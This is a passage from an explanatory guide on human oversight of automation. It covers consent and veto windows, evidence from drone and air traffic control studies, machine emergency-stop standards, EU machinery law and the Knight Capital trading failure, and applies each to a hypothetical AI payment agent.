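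A second approver helps less than one might hope. Olson reports that the other crew member catches relatively few errors because both pilots understand the situation and the automation in much the same way. Two clerks who read the same screen have the same weakness. A second check helps more when it uses different information, for example when a controller compares the aircraft's intended route with the one on the ground system, or someone calls a supplier at a number that did not come from the invoice.

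### The case for keeping consent

All the pilots in the experiment worked under management by consent, so their failures do not show that pilots would do better with a veto (management by exception). A pilot who does not recognise a bad action when asked to approve it is unlikely to recognise it when it is announced and no reply is required. Approval still has the advantage when a pilot does not answer, even if this is rare.

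Requiring approval also means that the operator checks an action before it happens, when a mistake is easiest to correct. The pilots who missed the impossible descent had to diagnose an unexpected climb while it was happening, and some diagnosed it wrongly. Olson concludes that monitoring afterwards is often ineffective and that procedures should concentrate on finding errors while pilots are instructing the automation. A request for approval is a natural time to look for those errors.

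Better requests can help only up to a point. Olson cites a study of a flight-planning aid that sometimes did not account for where hazardous weather was heading. Pilots had full authority to refuse its risky suggestions, but often accepted them because its reasoning was too complex for them to assess. If an operator cannot evaluate a proposal even with a good screen and enough time, the organisation needs an independent check on the software or a tighter limit on what it may propose. It should not count the operator's approval as a safeguard.

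Waiting for approval is not always safe in the air. If an A320's pilots do not approve the descent, the aircraft stays level, and the longer it waits, the more steeply it must descend to reach the same runway. Approval suits decisions that the crew can make early, such as accepting a descent several minutes before it begins.

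## Allowing a limited time to veto

A veto avoids the delay of waiting for approval, but the operator has to notice the announcement, judge the action and object before the veto window closes. In the prevention formulas, too short a window lowers *a*, the chance that the operator looks in time, and haste lowers *d*, the chance of recognising an error.

Operators can notice a problem long before they understand it. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) asked five experienced operators to monitor the condition of five simulated drones. The operators first compared numbers on a screen with a paper checklist, which took five minutes for each drone. The researchers then showed all five drones at once and marked abnormal values. Operators now noticed most faults within about five seconds, but still took about 13 minutes to find the source of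 a fault. A 30-second veto window would therefore give them time to notice most faults but not to find the source.

### Thirty seconds to stop a drone from firing

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a veto window in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. After up to two hours of training, each of the 12 participants, mostly students and military officers, supervised four drones in two 30-minute sessions. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of three, each with a different level of automation.

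| Group | What the computer provided | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets and times | The participant |
| Passive | A colour-coded timeline | The participant |
| Active | The timeline, forecasts of busy periods and suggested schedule changes | The participant |
| Super-active | The timeline | The computer, unless the participant vetoed the action |

In the super-active group, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming and each firing. It named the target and action and counted down the seconds. Participants therefore had two chances to stop an attack.

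One session contained seven unexpected events, such as new targets and new danger areas, and the other contained 13, some of them less than a minute apart. Headquarters also cancelled some targets during the sessions. Each cancellation arrived as a red message in a chat window, with a sound, and a participant who missed it could destroy something headquarters wanted left alone.

The researchers scored each session from 0 to 1,000. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller report on the experiment, gives an overall average of 734 and a range from 122 to 1,000. Scores were clearly lower under heavy replanning. In that condition, the veto group scored significantly higher than the active group, whose members spent too much time rearranging their schedules, but not significantly higher than the other two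 groups.

Participants wrongly destroyed seven targets under heavy replanning and one under light replanning, a statistically significant difference. Each person had roughly three opportunities for this error in the heavy session and two in the light one, depending on where they had sent the drones, so the error rates were about 19% and 4%.

The veto group destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell inferred that its members had become complacent and suggested automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without looking for evidence against it. The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the four groups was far from statistically significant (p = 0.878, where researchers usually require a value below 0.05), and each group had only three members. The manual group, whose weapons fired only on a participant's command, made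 the most errors of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these participants carried out cancelled attacks because they were overloaded or too intent on keeping up a routine of scanning the screens.

The veto box also lacked the information needed to spot a mistake. It showed which target the drone was about to attack, but the news that headquarters had cancelled the target was in the chat window, so participants had to connect the two. In the veto group's sessions, participants correctly called off an arming or firing 13 times, but used the box for only five of these. The other eight times, they deleted the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. They seem to have acted on the chat message instead of waiting for a countdown to remind them.

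Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but acceptable for lower-risk work such as reconnaissance. The harm a wrong shot can do is a good reason for caution, but the experiment can't show that requiring approval would be safer, because none of the groups had a computer that prepared each shot and waited for the operator to approve it.

### Why studies of consent and exception disagree

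Heath Ruff and colleagues compared management by consent with management by exception, using up to four simulated drones. According to Porat and colleagues, the 2002 study found that consent produced better performance than exception or manual control. Cummings and Mitchell report that the 2004 follow-up found no difference, but *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) cites both studies as evidence for consent.

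Differences between the tasks could explain why consent helps in one experiment and not in another. Each request for consent takes some of the operator's attention, so the burden grows with the number of drones and the pace of events. This fits the preferences of airline pilots, who favoured consent less when time was short. The automation's reliability also matters, because checking an imperfect proposal may take more time than the automation saves. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a later Air Force experiment in which participants took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they spent time checking an aid that was sometimes wrong.

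"Consent" also refers to different arrangements. Cummings and Mitchell compare their active group, which did worst in their experiment, with Ruff's consent condition. But the active group's computer suggested changes to the schedule, and participants got into trouble by pursuing too many of them. We can infer little from this about a computer that prepares an action and waits for the operator to approve or reject it. Ruff's studies also gave each drone a single level of automation for everything it did, whereas Cummings and Mitchell varied the level only for managing the mission and its weapons.

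Approval does not prevent automation bias either. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which armed drones proposed plans and operators accepted or rejected them. The proposals were usually right, and operators came to accept them automatically. The drones then hit more objects that were not targets.

The same article discusses a real case in which a veto failed. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute the failure to automation bias, but also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training. More time would not necessarily help an operator who can't tell a friendly aircraft from a missile.

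### Too early or too late

A payment or a missile launch is a single event that an operator can accept or stop. In other work, the operator oversees a continuous process and must decide when to intervene in a developing problem. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this decision in air traffic control. Under a proposal at the time, aircraft would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

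The researchers brought together four experienced controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher to look at a drawing of a future radar screen. In the scenario, two streams of aircraft were about to cross. One aircraft had just reported that it was starting to climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed. Nobody knew how high it would go or where it would land.

One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Others replied that this would cause a mad scramble and might require twice the necessary spacing. The group considered asking every aircraft to announce its manoeuvres, but that would flood the controller with messages. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft could make things worse, because those behind would still choose their own routes. A general warning was little use because nobody could predict what the silent aircraft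 would do. The group agreed on none of these plans and left the other aircraft to avoid the silent one themselves.

Dekker and Woods describe this as a double bind. A controller who intervenes early does not yet know which aircraft are in danger, and so has to restrict many of them, which slows traffic and is hard to justify to pilots and airlines. A controller who waits will have better evidence, but must then give detailed instructions to a few aircraft while the situation is getting worse. They argue that training and experience can't remove the dilemma. They observed one small group with a static picture and no time limit, so the study shows how hard the choice is but not how often controllers would get it wrong.

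Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a reason to step in. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly from an exception. An anomaly is a departure from how the operator expects the process to behave, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An exception is a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly is not coping, or soon won't be. If the pilots have already agreed who will turn, the anomaly needs no intervention.

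A changed account number on an invoice is an anomaly. The clerk can leave it alone if the payment agent responds by holding the invoice until someone has telephoned the supplier, but has an exception to deal with if the agent schedules the payment as usual. The announcement should therefore include both the anomaly and what the agent has done about it.

Computers can detect many anomalies by comparing a measurement with a threshold, but they are worse at detecting exceptions. Dekker and Woods warn that designers typically set these threshold alarms to go off either too early, before the operator can tell whether there is a real problem, or too late for the operator to do much about it. They prefer automation that continuously shows how much effort it needs to stay on target.

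*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a Boeing 747 that lost an engine at 41,000 feet near San Francisco in 1985. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, but the crew were watching the falling airspeed and did not realise how much it was correcting. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. A display of the growing correction could have given the crew a reason to step in earlier, and some idea of what would happen when they did.

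### When there is no time for a veto

Inagaki compares how much time different warnings give people to respond. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach to another aircraft, an airliner's collision-avoidance system instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and they are supposed to respond within five seconds. A ground-proximity warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before a crash, and the driver is unlikely to have a pilot's training.

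Designers can let the machine act if the human does not, as it does under a veto. Inagaki's example is an automatic system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is near. The computer does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard enough, but flies the manoeuvre itself if the pilot doesn't respond. This suits a pilot who may have lost consciousness.

For emergencies that allow no wait, Inagaki uses an extra level, 6.5, on the ten-level scale, between level 6 (veto) and level 7 (action followed by notice). At this level the computer announces the action and carries it out at once. The announcement is meant to prevent the confusion people feel when a machine suddenly does something they didn't ask for. They cannot veto the action, but they may still have abort authority if the design includes an override.

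Inagaki also analysed engine failures during take-off, where the time available changes from second to second. Before each flight the crew calculates a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should normally stop. Once the aircraft has reached V1, the pilot should continue, because the remaining runway may be too short to stop on. If the aircraft gains 4 knots every second, a failure 40 knots below V1 leaves ten seconds to start braking, but a failure 6 knots below leaves only a second and a half. A five-second veto window would be usable in the first case but would make a safe stop impossible in the second.

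Inagaki concluded that the pilot should have authority during take-off while the aircraft is well below V1. Very close to V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate, for example because it is unclear whether the engine has failed.

### Warning the driver or braking automatically

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare two ways for a car to respond when the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver has not braked. The car can warn the driver, in which case nothing happens unless the driver acts, or it can brake by itself. Both depend on the computer recognising the danger and detecting that the driver is not braking. A warning also depends on the driver responding in time:

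collisions prevented by a warning = P(danger recognised) × P(lack of braking detected) × P(driver responds)

collisions prevented by automatic braking = P(danger recognised) × P(lack of braking detected)

Automatic braking can therefore never prevent fewer of these collisions than a warning from the same computer. But the computer may also see danger where there is none. The chance of a needless intervention in a safe situation is the same for both designs:

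needless interventions = P(danger reported when safe) × P(lack of braking detected)

The following values are invented to illustrate the comparison. In 10,000 situations the driver is not braking, and ten of these would lead to a collision. The computer recognises 95% of dangers, detects a lack of braking 99% of the time and wrongly reports danger in one safe situation out of 1,000. Drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings.

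| | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 10 | 10 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7 = 6.6 | 10 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 9.4 |
| Needless interventions, out of 9,990 | 9,990 × 0.001 × 0.99 = 9.9 | 9,990 × 0.001 × 0.99 = 9.9 |

Safe situations are so much more common than dangerous ones that about half of all interventions are needless, even though the computer misjudges only one safe situation in 1,000. A needless warning annoys the driver, while needless braking may cause the car behind to hit this one. If that happens one time in 20, automatic braking causes about 0.5 collisions and prevents 9.4. This net benefit of 8.9 makes it clearly better than the warning.

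Now suppose the computer wrongly reports danger in one safe situation out of 100. It then brakes needlessly about 99 times, which causes about five collisions and reduces the net benefit of automatic braking to 4.5. The warning, at 6.6, is now better, but only if drivers keep responding after about ten false alarms for every true one. If their response rate fell from 70% to 40%, warnings would prevent only 3.8 collisions, and automatic braking would again be better.

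The computer could reduce its errors by observing for longer before it intervenes. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this delay harms a warning more than automatic braking, because a warned driver still needs time to react. A veto window before automatic braking would have the same drawback. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during a one-second window, and few drivers could judge in that time whether the alarm was false.

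### Must the human have final authority?

These results conflict with the principle that the human must have final authority over the machine. The principle is common in human-centred automation, the design approach that Billings promoted, and there are good reasons for it. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and a computer with faulty sensors may do the wrong thing. People can also use information that the machine lacks, as the drone operators did when they read that headquarters had cancelled a target.

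Inagaki and Sheridan reply that whether the principle is right depends on the context. People can overlook a danger, misunderstand it or run out of time. If a machine detects that the driver has not reacted to an imminent collision, requiring it to wait for permission puts the driver's authority above the driver's life. They add that it may be unwise to blame people for an accident they had almost no time to prevent, merely because they held all the authority.

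An operator's final authority can lead to an accident. In July 2002, two airliners with collision-avoidance systems were on course to collide over southern Germany. The systems issued coordinated advisories, one to descend and the other to climb. Both crews descended, and the aircraft collided. The crew advised to climb had the authority to disregard its system, but doing so defeated the coordination on which both aircraft depended.

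Designers do not always have to choose between the two positions. Inagaki and Sheridan describe two ways a car could respond when its driver starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. "Hard" protection temporarily ignores the driver's steering, while "soft" protection makes the wheel stiffer but lets a determined driver turn it anyway. Soft protection keeps the driver in charge and still makes a careless mistake harder to commit. It suits situations where the driver may know of something the car has not detected, such as an obstacle in the present lane. It is less suitable when the driver is likely to panic and push harder.

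### How long should the window be?

A veto window has to cover the whole time from the announcement to the objection:

shortest usable window = time before the operator looks + time spent on earlier announcements + time to judge and object

The veto window also has to end while the action can still be effective. If the shortest usable window is longer than the action can be delayed, no timer setting will make the veto work. The organisation then has to ask the operator earlier, reduce the number of announcements or let the machine act at once with an override.

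A veto window that matches the average response time will be too short for about half of the responses. The company should instead test operators with planted errors at busy times and base the window on a slow result, such as the time within which they made 95% of their correct objections. It should also report how many errors the operators never recognised, because a longer window may not help with those.

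The clerk's longest regular delay is lunch. Suppose the company exempts 900 low-risk payments and announces the other 100 evenly over an eight-hour day, and the clerk needs two minutes to check each one. During an hour's lunch, 12 or 13 announcements accumulate. With a 30-minute window, about six of those payments go out before the clerk returns. If the clerk starts with the oldest, each check is finished within 62 minutes of the announcement, so a 65-minute window would cover the whole lunch hour.

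The timer should also stop at the end of the working day, or payments announced in the last hour will go out overnight. If it stops whenever the clerk is away, payments wait for the clerk's return, as they would under approval. But unlike under approval, a clerk who is present and distracted can still let a bad payment through by doing nothing.

### Signs in the logs that a window is too short

A low number of objections can mean that the machine makes few mistakes or that nobody is checking. To distinguish the two cases, the system should record when it announced each action, when the operator opened the announcement, when the operator objected and when the action took place. The company can then sort the wrong actions that went ahead by what happened during the veto window.

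| What the log shows | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the announcement in time | The operator was away, busy or unaware of it | A clearer alert, fewer announcements or a longer window |
| The operator was still checking when time ran out | Judging takes longer than the window allows | A longer window or better information on the screen |
| The objection came after the action | The window was slightly too short | A longer window, based on how late the objections were |
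| The operator closed the announcement early without objecting | The operator did not recognise the error | Better information or an independent check |

If many successful objections arrive in the last few seconds, others have probably come too late. The company should also compare quiet and busy periods, because a window that is long enough in light traffic may be too short when many announcements arrive close together. The drone operators similarly made most of their errors under heavy replanning. The count has to include every way of stopping an action. In the drone experiment, a log that recorded only the veto box would have missed eight of the 13 correct cancellations.

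To test whether the clerk has too little time, the company can plant errors, give the clerk 30 minutes to veto some and 65 minutes to veto others, and compare how many the clerk stops in each group. If the longer window makes no difference, the clerk needs better information instead of more time.

The company should also investigate the payments that the clerk vetoed. Dekker and Woods note that an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary, since the accident it was meant to prevent never happens. Controllers may then drift back to intervening late until a near miss frightens them into acting early again. The company can call the supplier to find out whether a vetoed invoice was forged, and the clerk can learn from the answer.

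## Building a stop function that works: machinery, robots and trading systems

Once a veto window has closed, the operator can only try to abort the action. Machine builders have worked on abort authority for decades. Their standards specify in detail how a machine should stop and what may restart it, and they limit how far safety may depend on someone pressing a button.

### Three ways to stop a machine

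IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power that drives the machine. The first three columns below follow the summary in *Stop Categories*, a page by the robot arm maker Universal Robots.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
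|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller removes power at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The controller brings the machine to an orderly stop and then removes power | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The controller brings the machine to an orderly stop | On | No |

The *Emergency stop considerations* section of JVL's motor manual quotes the standard's rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the motor powered, so a fault or stray command can make it move again. According to the glossary entry *Stop Category* by the sensor maker wenglor, category 2 is only for changes of operating mode.

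Category 0 is not always the safest of the three, because cutting the power can itself hurt someone. Leuze, another sensor maker, gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake, which drops under its own weight when its compressed air is shut off. A magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece with an electromagnet, may release the workpiece while it is still spinning. A saw blade can keep turning for some time after the power is cut, whereas a powered motor can slow it down.

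Designers should therefore cut power at once only if this creates no further hazard. *Stop and emergency stop function*, by the motor and drive maker Kollmorgen, gives a controlled stop as the alternative. It also distinguishes an emergency stop from "emergency off", which disconnects the electricity to protect people from electric shock. Someone touching a live cable needs emergency off, even if nothing is moving.

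Software can have the same problem. If the payments company kills its agent halfway through a batch, nobody may know which transfers the bank has already received. An orderly stop would let the agent finish and record the current payment before shutting down, but that payment might be wrong.

### What an emergency stop must do

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the general rules for emergency stops in ISO 13850. The current version, *Safety of machinery* (2015), applies to all machines except hand-held and hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

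The emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode, including maintenance and adjustment. A single human action must trigger it, so a stop command that requires a password, or a menu followed by a confirmation box, would not meet the requirement.

The emergency stop overrides all other functions and operations, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as those that release trapped people or put out fires. It also must not disable equipment that keeps the stop safe, so a magnetic chuck or a brake may need to stay powered.

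The stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and until then no start command may affect the stopped operations. Resetting the stop must not restart the machine. The operator has to give a separate start command, which protects a colleague who is still reaching into the machine when someone releases the button.

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be designed so that the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to consider the consequences. The stop must end the hazardous movement without creating new hazards or requiring further human intervention. If a machine can only stop safely in a certain sequence, its designers have to build that sequence into the stop.

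The last requirement removes much of the dilemma that Dekker and Woods's air traffic controllers faced over when to intervene. A worker who sees a sleeve caught in a roller does not have to choose between possible interventions or predict their effects. The worker may still hesitate because stopping loses production, and will hesitate more if the employer reprimands people for needless stops.

### Why the button is only a backup

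ISO 13850 calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from using it as a substitute for safeguards. An earlier edition (ISO, 1996) already described it as a backup, for example in case another safeguard fails.

An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time, and the person in danger may be unable to do either. Leuze explains that the emergency stop therefore ranks below technical protective measures and changes to the machine's construction. A designer should first remove the hazard, for example by choosing a motor too weak to crush a hand. If that is impossible, a fence, an interlocked gate or a sensor should keep people and moving parts apart.

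Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a worker. The worker takes one second to notice it and press the button, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. A cautious calculation treats the arm as if it kept its full speed until it stopped:

distance = speed × (time to press + time to stop) = 1 m/s × (1 s + 0.3 s) = 1.3 m

With steady braking, the arm would travel 1.15 metres, because its average speed while slowing down is half its original speed. In either case, the arm covers most of the distance while the person is still reacting. Halving the stopping time with a better brake would shorten the distance by at most 15 centimetres.

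The table compares this with a sensor that detects the worker and sends the stop command in 0.1 seconds, and with an arm that moves at only 0.25 metres per second. It uses the cautious calculation and assumes that stopping always takes 0.3 seconds.

| What triggers the stop | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The worker, after 1 second | 1.3 m | 0.33 m |
| A sensor, after 0.1 seconds | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |

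If the arm starts moving toward a worker from 1 metre away, it reaches the worker just as they press the button. The worker is authorised to press the button, but doing so cannot prevent the injury.

Because the standard does not rely on the operator as the main means of prevention, an employer cannot fairly excuse an injury by saying that nobody pressed the stop button. An investigator should first ask the manufacturer, the company that installed the robot and the employer why the arm could reach a person at that speed, and which safeguard should have stopped it. The worker's conduct can still matter, for example if the worker had bypassed a gate or watched a colleague in difficulty for a minute without pressing the button.

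### Robots that share a space with people

Collaborative robots, or cobots, often work without a fence, so people can get close to a moving arm. Their safety rules are in ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the whole installation, including its tools, workpieces and surroundings. Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, because an otherwise safe arm becomes dangerous when someone attaches a knife to it.

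The standard covers several functions that people may loosely call "stopping the robot".

| Function | What sets it off | What the robot does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone presses a button | Ceases all hazardous functions | Notice the danger and press |
| Protective stop | A safeguard, such as a gate switch or a presence sensor | Ceases the hazardous functions that the safeguard is meant to control | Nothing |
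| Monitored standstill | The control system, once the arm is still | Stays still with power on, while the system checks for movement | Nothing |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The measured distance between person and robot | Slows down or stops to keep a safe distance | Nothing |

A protective stop can use the same stop categories as an emergency stop. According to the *Safety manual for robot*, which covers industrial robot arms, an installer can connect a presence sensor to the robot's controller and choose a category 0 or category 1 stop.

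Monitored standstill is useful when a person often needs to reach into the robot's space, for example to load a part. Cutting the power each time would be slow, so the motors stay powered while a safety system watches for movement and triggers a protective stop if the arm moves. This makes it safer than a plain category 2 stop, where nothing may be checking that the arm stays still.

Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm keep moving while people are nearby. The safe distance has to allow for the movement of both the person and the robot while the system detects the approach and stops the arm. Take the arm from the example, with a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, and a person who walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second:

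- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
- The arm covers at most 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 metres.

They must therefore be at least 1.04 metres apart when the stop begins, plus a margin for measurement error and for an outstretched hand. If the arm has already slowed to 0.25 metres per second, the minimum falls to 0.74 metres, so a system can let people come closer as the robot slows down. Part 2 has a binding annex on the separation distance, and Part 1 has one on measuring a robot's stopping time and stopping distance.

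Some applications allow contact but limit its force. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the robot safety specialist Matthias Umbreit, explains that Part 2 sets pressure and force limits for such contact. It distinguishes contact that clamps a hand in place from contact that pushes an arm aside. This protection, too, works even if the person doesn't notice the robot approaching.

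The new edition's reliability requirements also show how little it depends on the emergency stop button. Umbreit reports that the 2011 edition required performance level d, on a scale from a (lowest) to e (highest), for all safety-related control functions. The 2025 edition sets a default for each function, which is still d for a protective stop but is now c for an emergency stop. On average, level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level c fewer than three. Designers can depart from the defaults if they carry out a more extensive risk assessment.

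Robots must have both a protective stop and an emergency stop, but the emergency stop can be the less reliable of the two. It is needed only when something else has gone wrong, while the protective stop may have to work every time a person walks up to the robot.

The 2025 edition also requires a normal stop that does not drop the load, for use at the end of a shift, for example. One purpose is to keep people from using the emergency stop for routine work. Frequent use could wear out the equipment, and colleagues may no longer treat a pressed button as a sign of danger.

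The standard covers only industrial workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and Part 1 does not apply to medical, military or consumer robots. A company that puts a robot arm in a shop cannot assume that customers will behave like trained adult workers.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

European Union (EU) law also covers the stop function. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Some older documents give the date as 14 January, which IBF Solutions lists among the dates the EU later corrected. Dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market under the directive before 20 January 2027.

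The regulation requires a normal stop control that brings the machine safely to a complete halt and has priority over the start controls. Once the machine has stopped, power to the motors concerned must be cut. If the work requires the power to stay on during a stop, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill. The regulation's term for this is "operational stop", and it serves the same purpose as monitored standstill.

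The rules for emergency stops closely match ISO 13850. The controls must be easy to see and quick to reach, and the function must be available in every operating mode. Releasing the device must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. Emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Where several machines work together, the stop must also halt related equipment, such as a conveyor feeding a robot, if it would be dangerous for that equipment to keep running.

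Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise them through design, then add protective measures, and only then tell users about the risks that remain. A warning to "keep a hand near the stop button" therefore cannot make up for a missing guard. Under the regulation, designers must also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is what an operator with only a stop button has to do.

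Several provisions determine what happens when a person does not respond or a connection fails. A power or network failure must not create a hazard or prevent a machine from stopping after someone has given the stop command. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time. Autonomous mobile machinery with a remote supervisor must not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

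The remote supervisor of an autonomous machine can only start or stop it or move it to a safe position. The machine's own control system must perform the safety functions, even when the supervisor gives an order. A warehouse with ten autonomous forklifts therefore cannot rely mainly on their supervisor to protect pedestrians. The forklifts must work inside a protected zone or detect people and obstacles themselves, and the risk assessment may require both.

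Checking a machine should include checking which editions of the standards it follows. *Robotics* (2025), in which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) adopts Part 1 as a European standard, depends on documents that include the 2015 edition of ISO 13850 and the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 with its 2021 amendment. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission listed both parts of the robot standard in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A machine that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. But this listing is under the old directive, so before relying on the standard after 20 January, manufacturers should check whether the Official Journal also lists it under the regulation.

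More rules will follow for machines that use AI for safety, for example to detect people with a camera. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a law in force since July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for such systems from the EU AI Act, which has its own rule on stop buttons, into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add these requirements.

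### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The Machinery Regulation covers products with moving parts, so it does not apply to a program that trades shares. On 1 August 2012, such a program cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split large customer orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once they had filled the large one. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

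In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. It reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

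When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without detecting that it had already bought or sold enough shares. In about 45 minutes, while SMARS processed 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake.

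Senior staff saw large positions building up soon after the opening, but Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then activated Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

Knight's staff had to diagnose the fault before they could stop the harm, and they misdiagnosed it. An emergency stop that met ISO 13850 would have let them halt all orders from SMARS with one action and look for the fault afterwards.

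The SEC found that several automatic controls were also missing. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check that could have revealed millions of orders that no customer had requested. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second.

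Knight's main tool for monitoring risk depended entirely on people watching it. It did not raise an alarm or display the limits, so viewers had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Stopping earlier would still have saved Knight a great deal, because its losses came from a process that kept adding to them. Aborting a single payment, by contrast, either recovers the money or doesn't. If Knight's positions grew at an even rate, a stop after five minutes would have left positions of about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion. A stop after one second, which only an automatic control could have achieved, would have left about $2.5 million.

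### Kill switches for trading firms

A kill switch in trading cancels a firm's outstanding orders or blocks new ones. The American rule that Knight broke, SEC Rule 15c3-5 or the Market Access Rule, requires brokers with market access to have automatic checks that reject orders before they reach an exchange if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if they look erroneous because of their price, size or duplication. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. The rule does not require a kill switch by name. The SEC had adopted it in 2010, so Knight's losses resulted from missing controls that the law already required.

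The EU explicitly requires a kill switch for algorithmic trading. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue to which it is connected. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel a faulty program's orders and leave the others in place. Its compliance staff must have direct access to the kill switch or be able at all times to contact someone who does.

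A companion regulation, (EU) 2017/584, also requires trading venues to have a kill switch. A venue can use it, for example, at the request of a firm that is technically unable to cancel its own orders. This is a sensible precaution, since the fault that makes a firm need its own kill switch may also have disabled that switch.

As in a factory, the switch is only one of several safeguards. The EU rules also require limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Another control counts how many times an algorithm has applied its strategy. When the count reaches a preset number, the system must shut down automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This works like a protective stop with a manual reset, and is meant to prevent the kind of endless repetition that caused Knight's losses.

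A kill switch cancels orders that nobody has yet accepted, but it cannot reverse completed trades, a limitation that a machine's emergency stop usually doesn't have. After SMARS stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions whose value changed with the market. Cancelling every order can also do harm if some were meant to reduce risk, just as cutting power to a machine can make it drop a load. A firm should therefore decide in advance which orders each switch will cancel and who will deal with the remaining positions.

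The firm should also measure how much its system does before it stops, just as robot makers measure how far a robot travels before it stops. SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second. If staff had needed ten seconds to reach a switch and the switch had taken another two seconds to work, about 18,000 more trades would have gone through. The payment agent normally sends about two payments a minute, so a clerk with a working stop button could halt it after one or two more payments. But if a fault made the agent send its whole day's payments in a few seconds, the clerk would have no time to react, and only an automatic limit on the number and total value of payments could contain the loss.

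## Setting approval and interruption rules for AI agents
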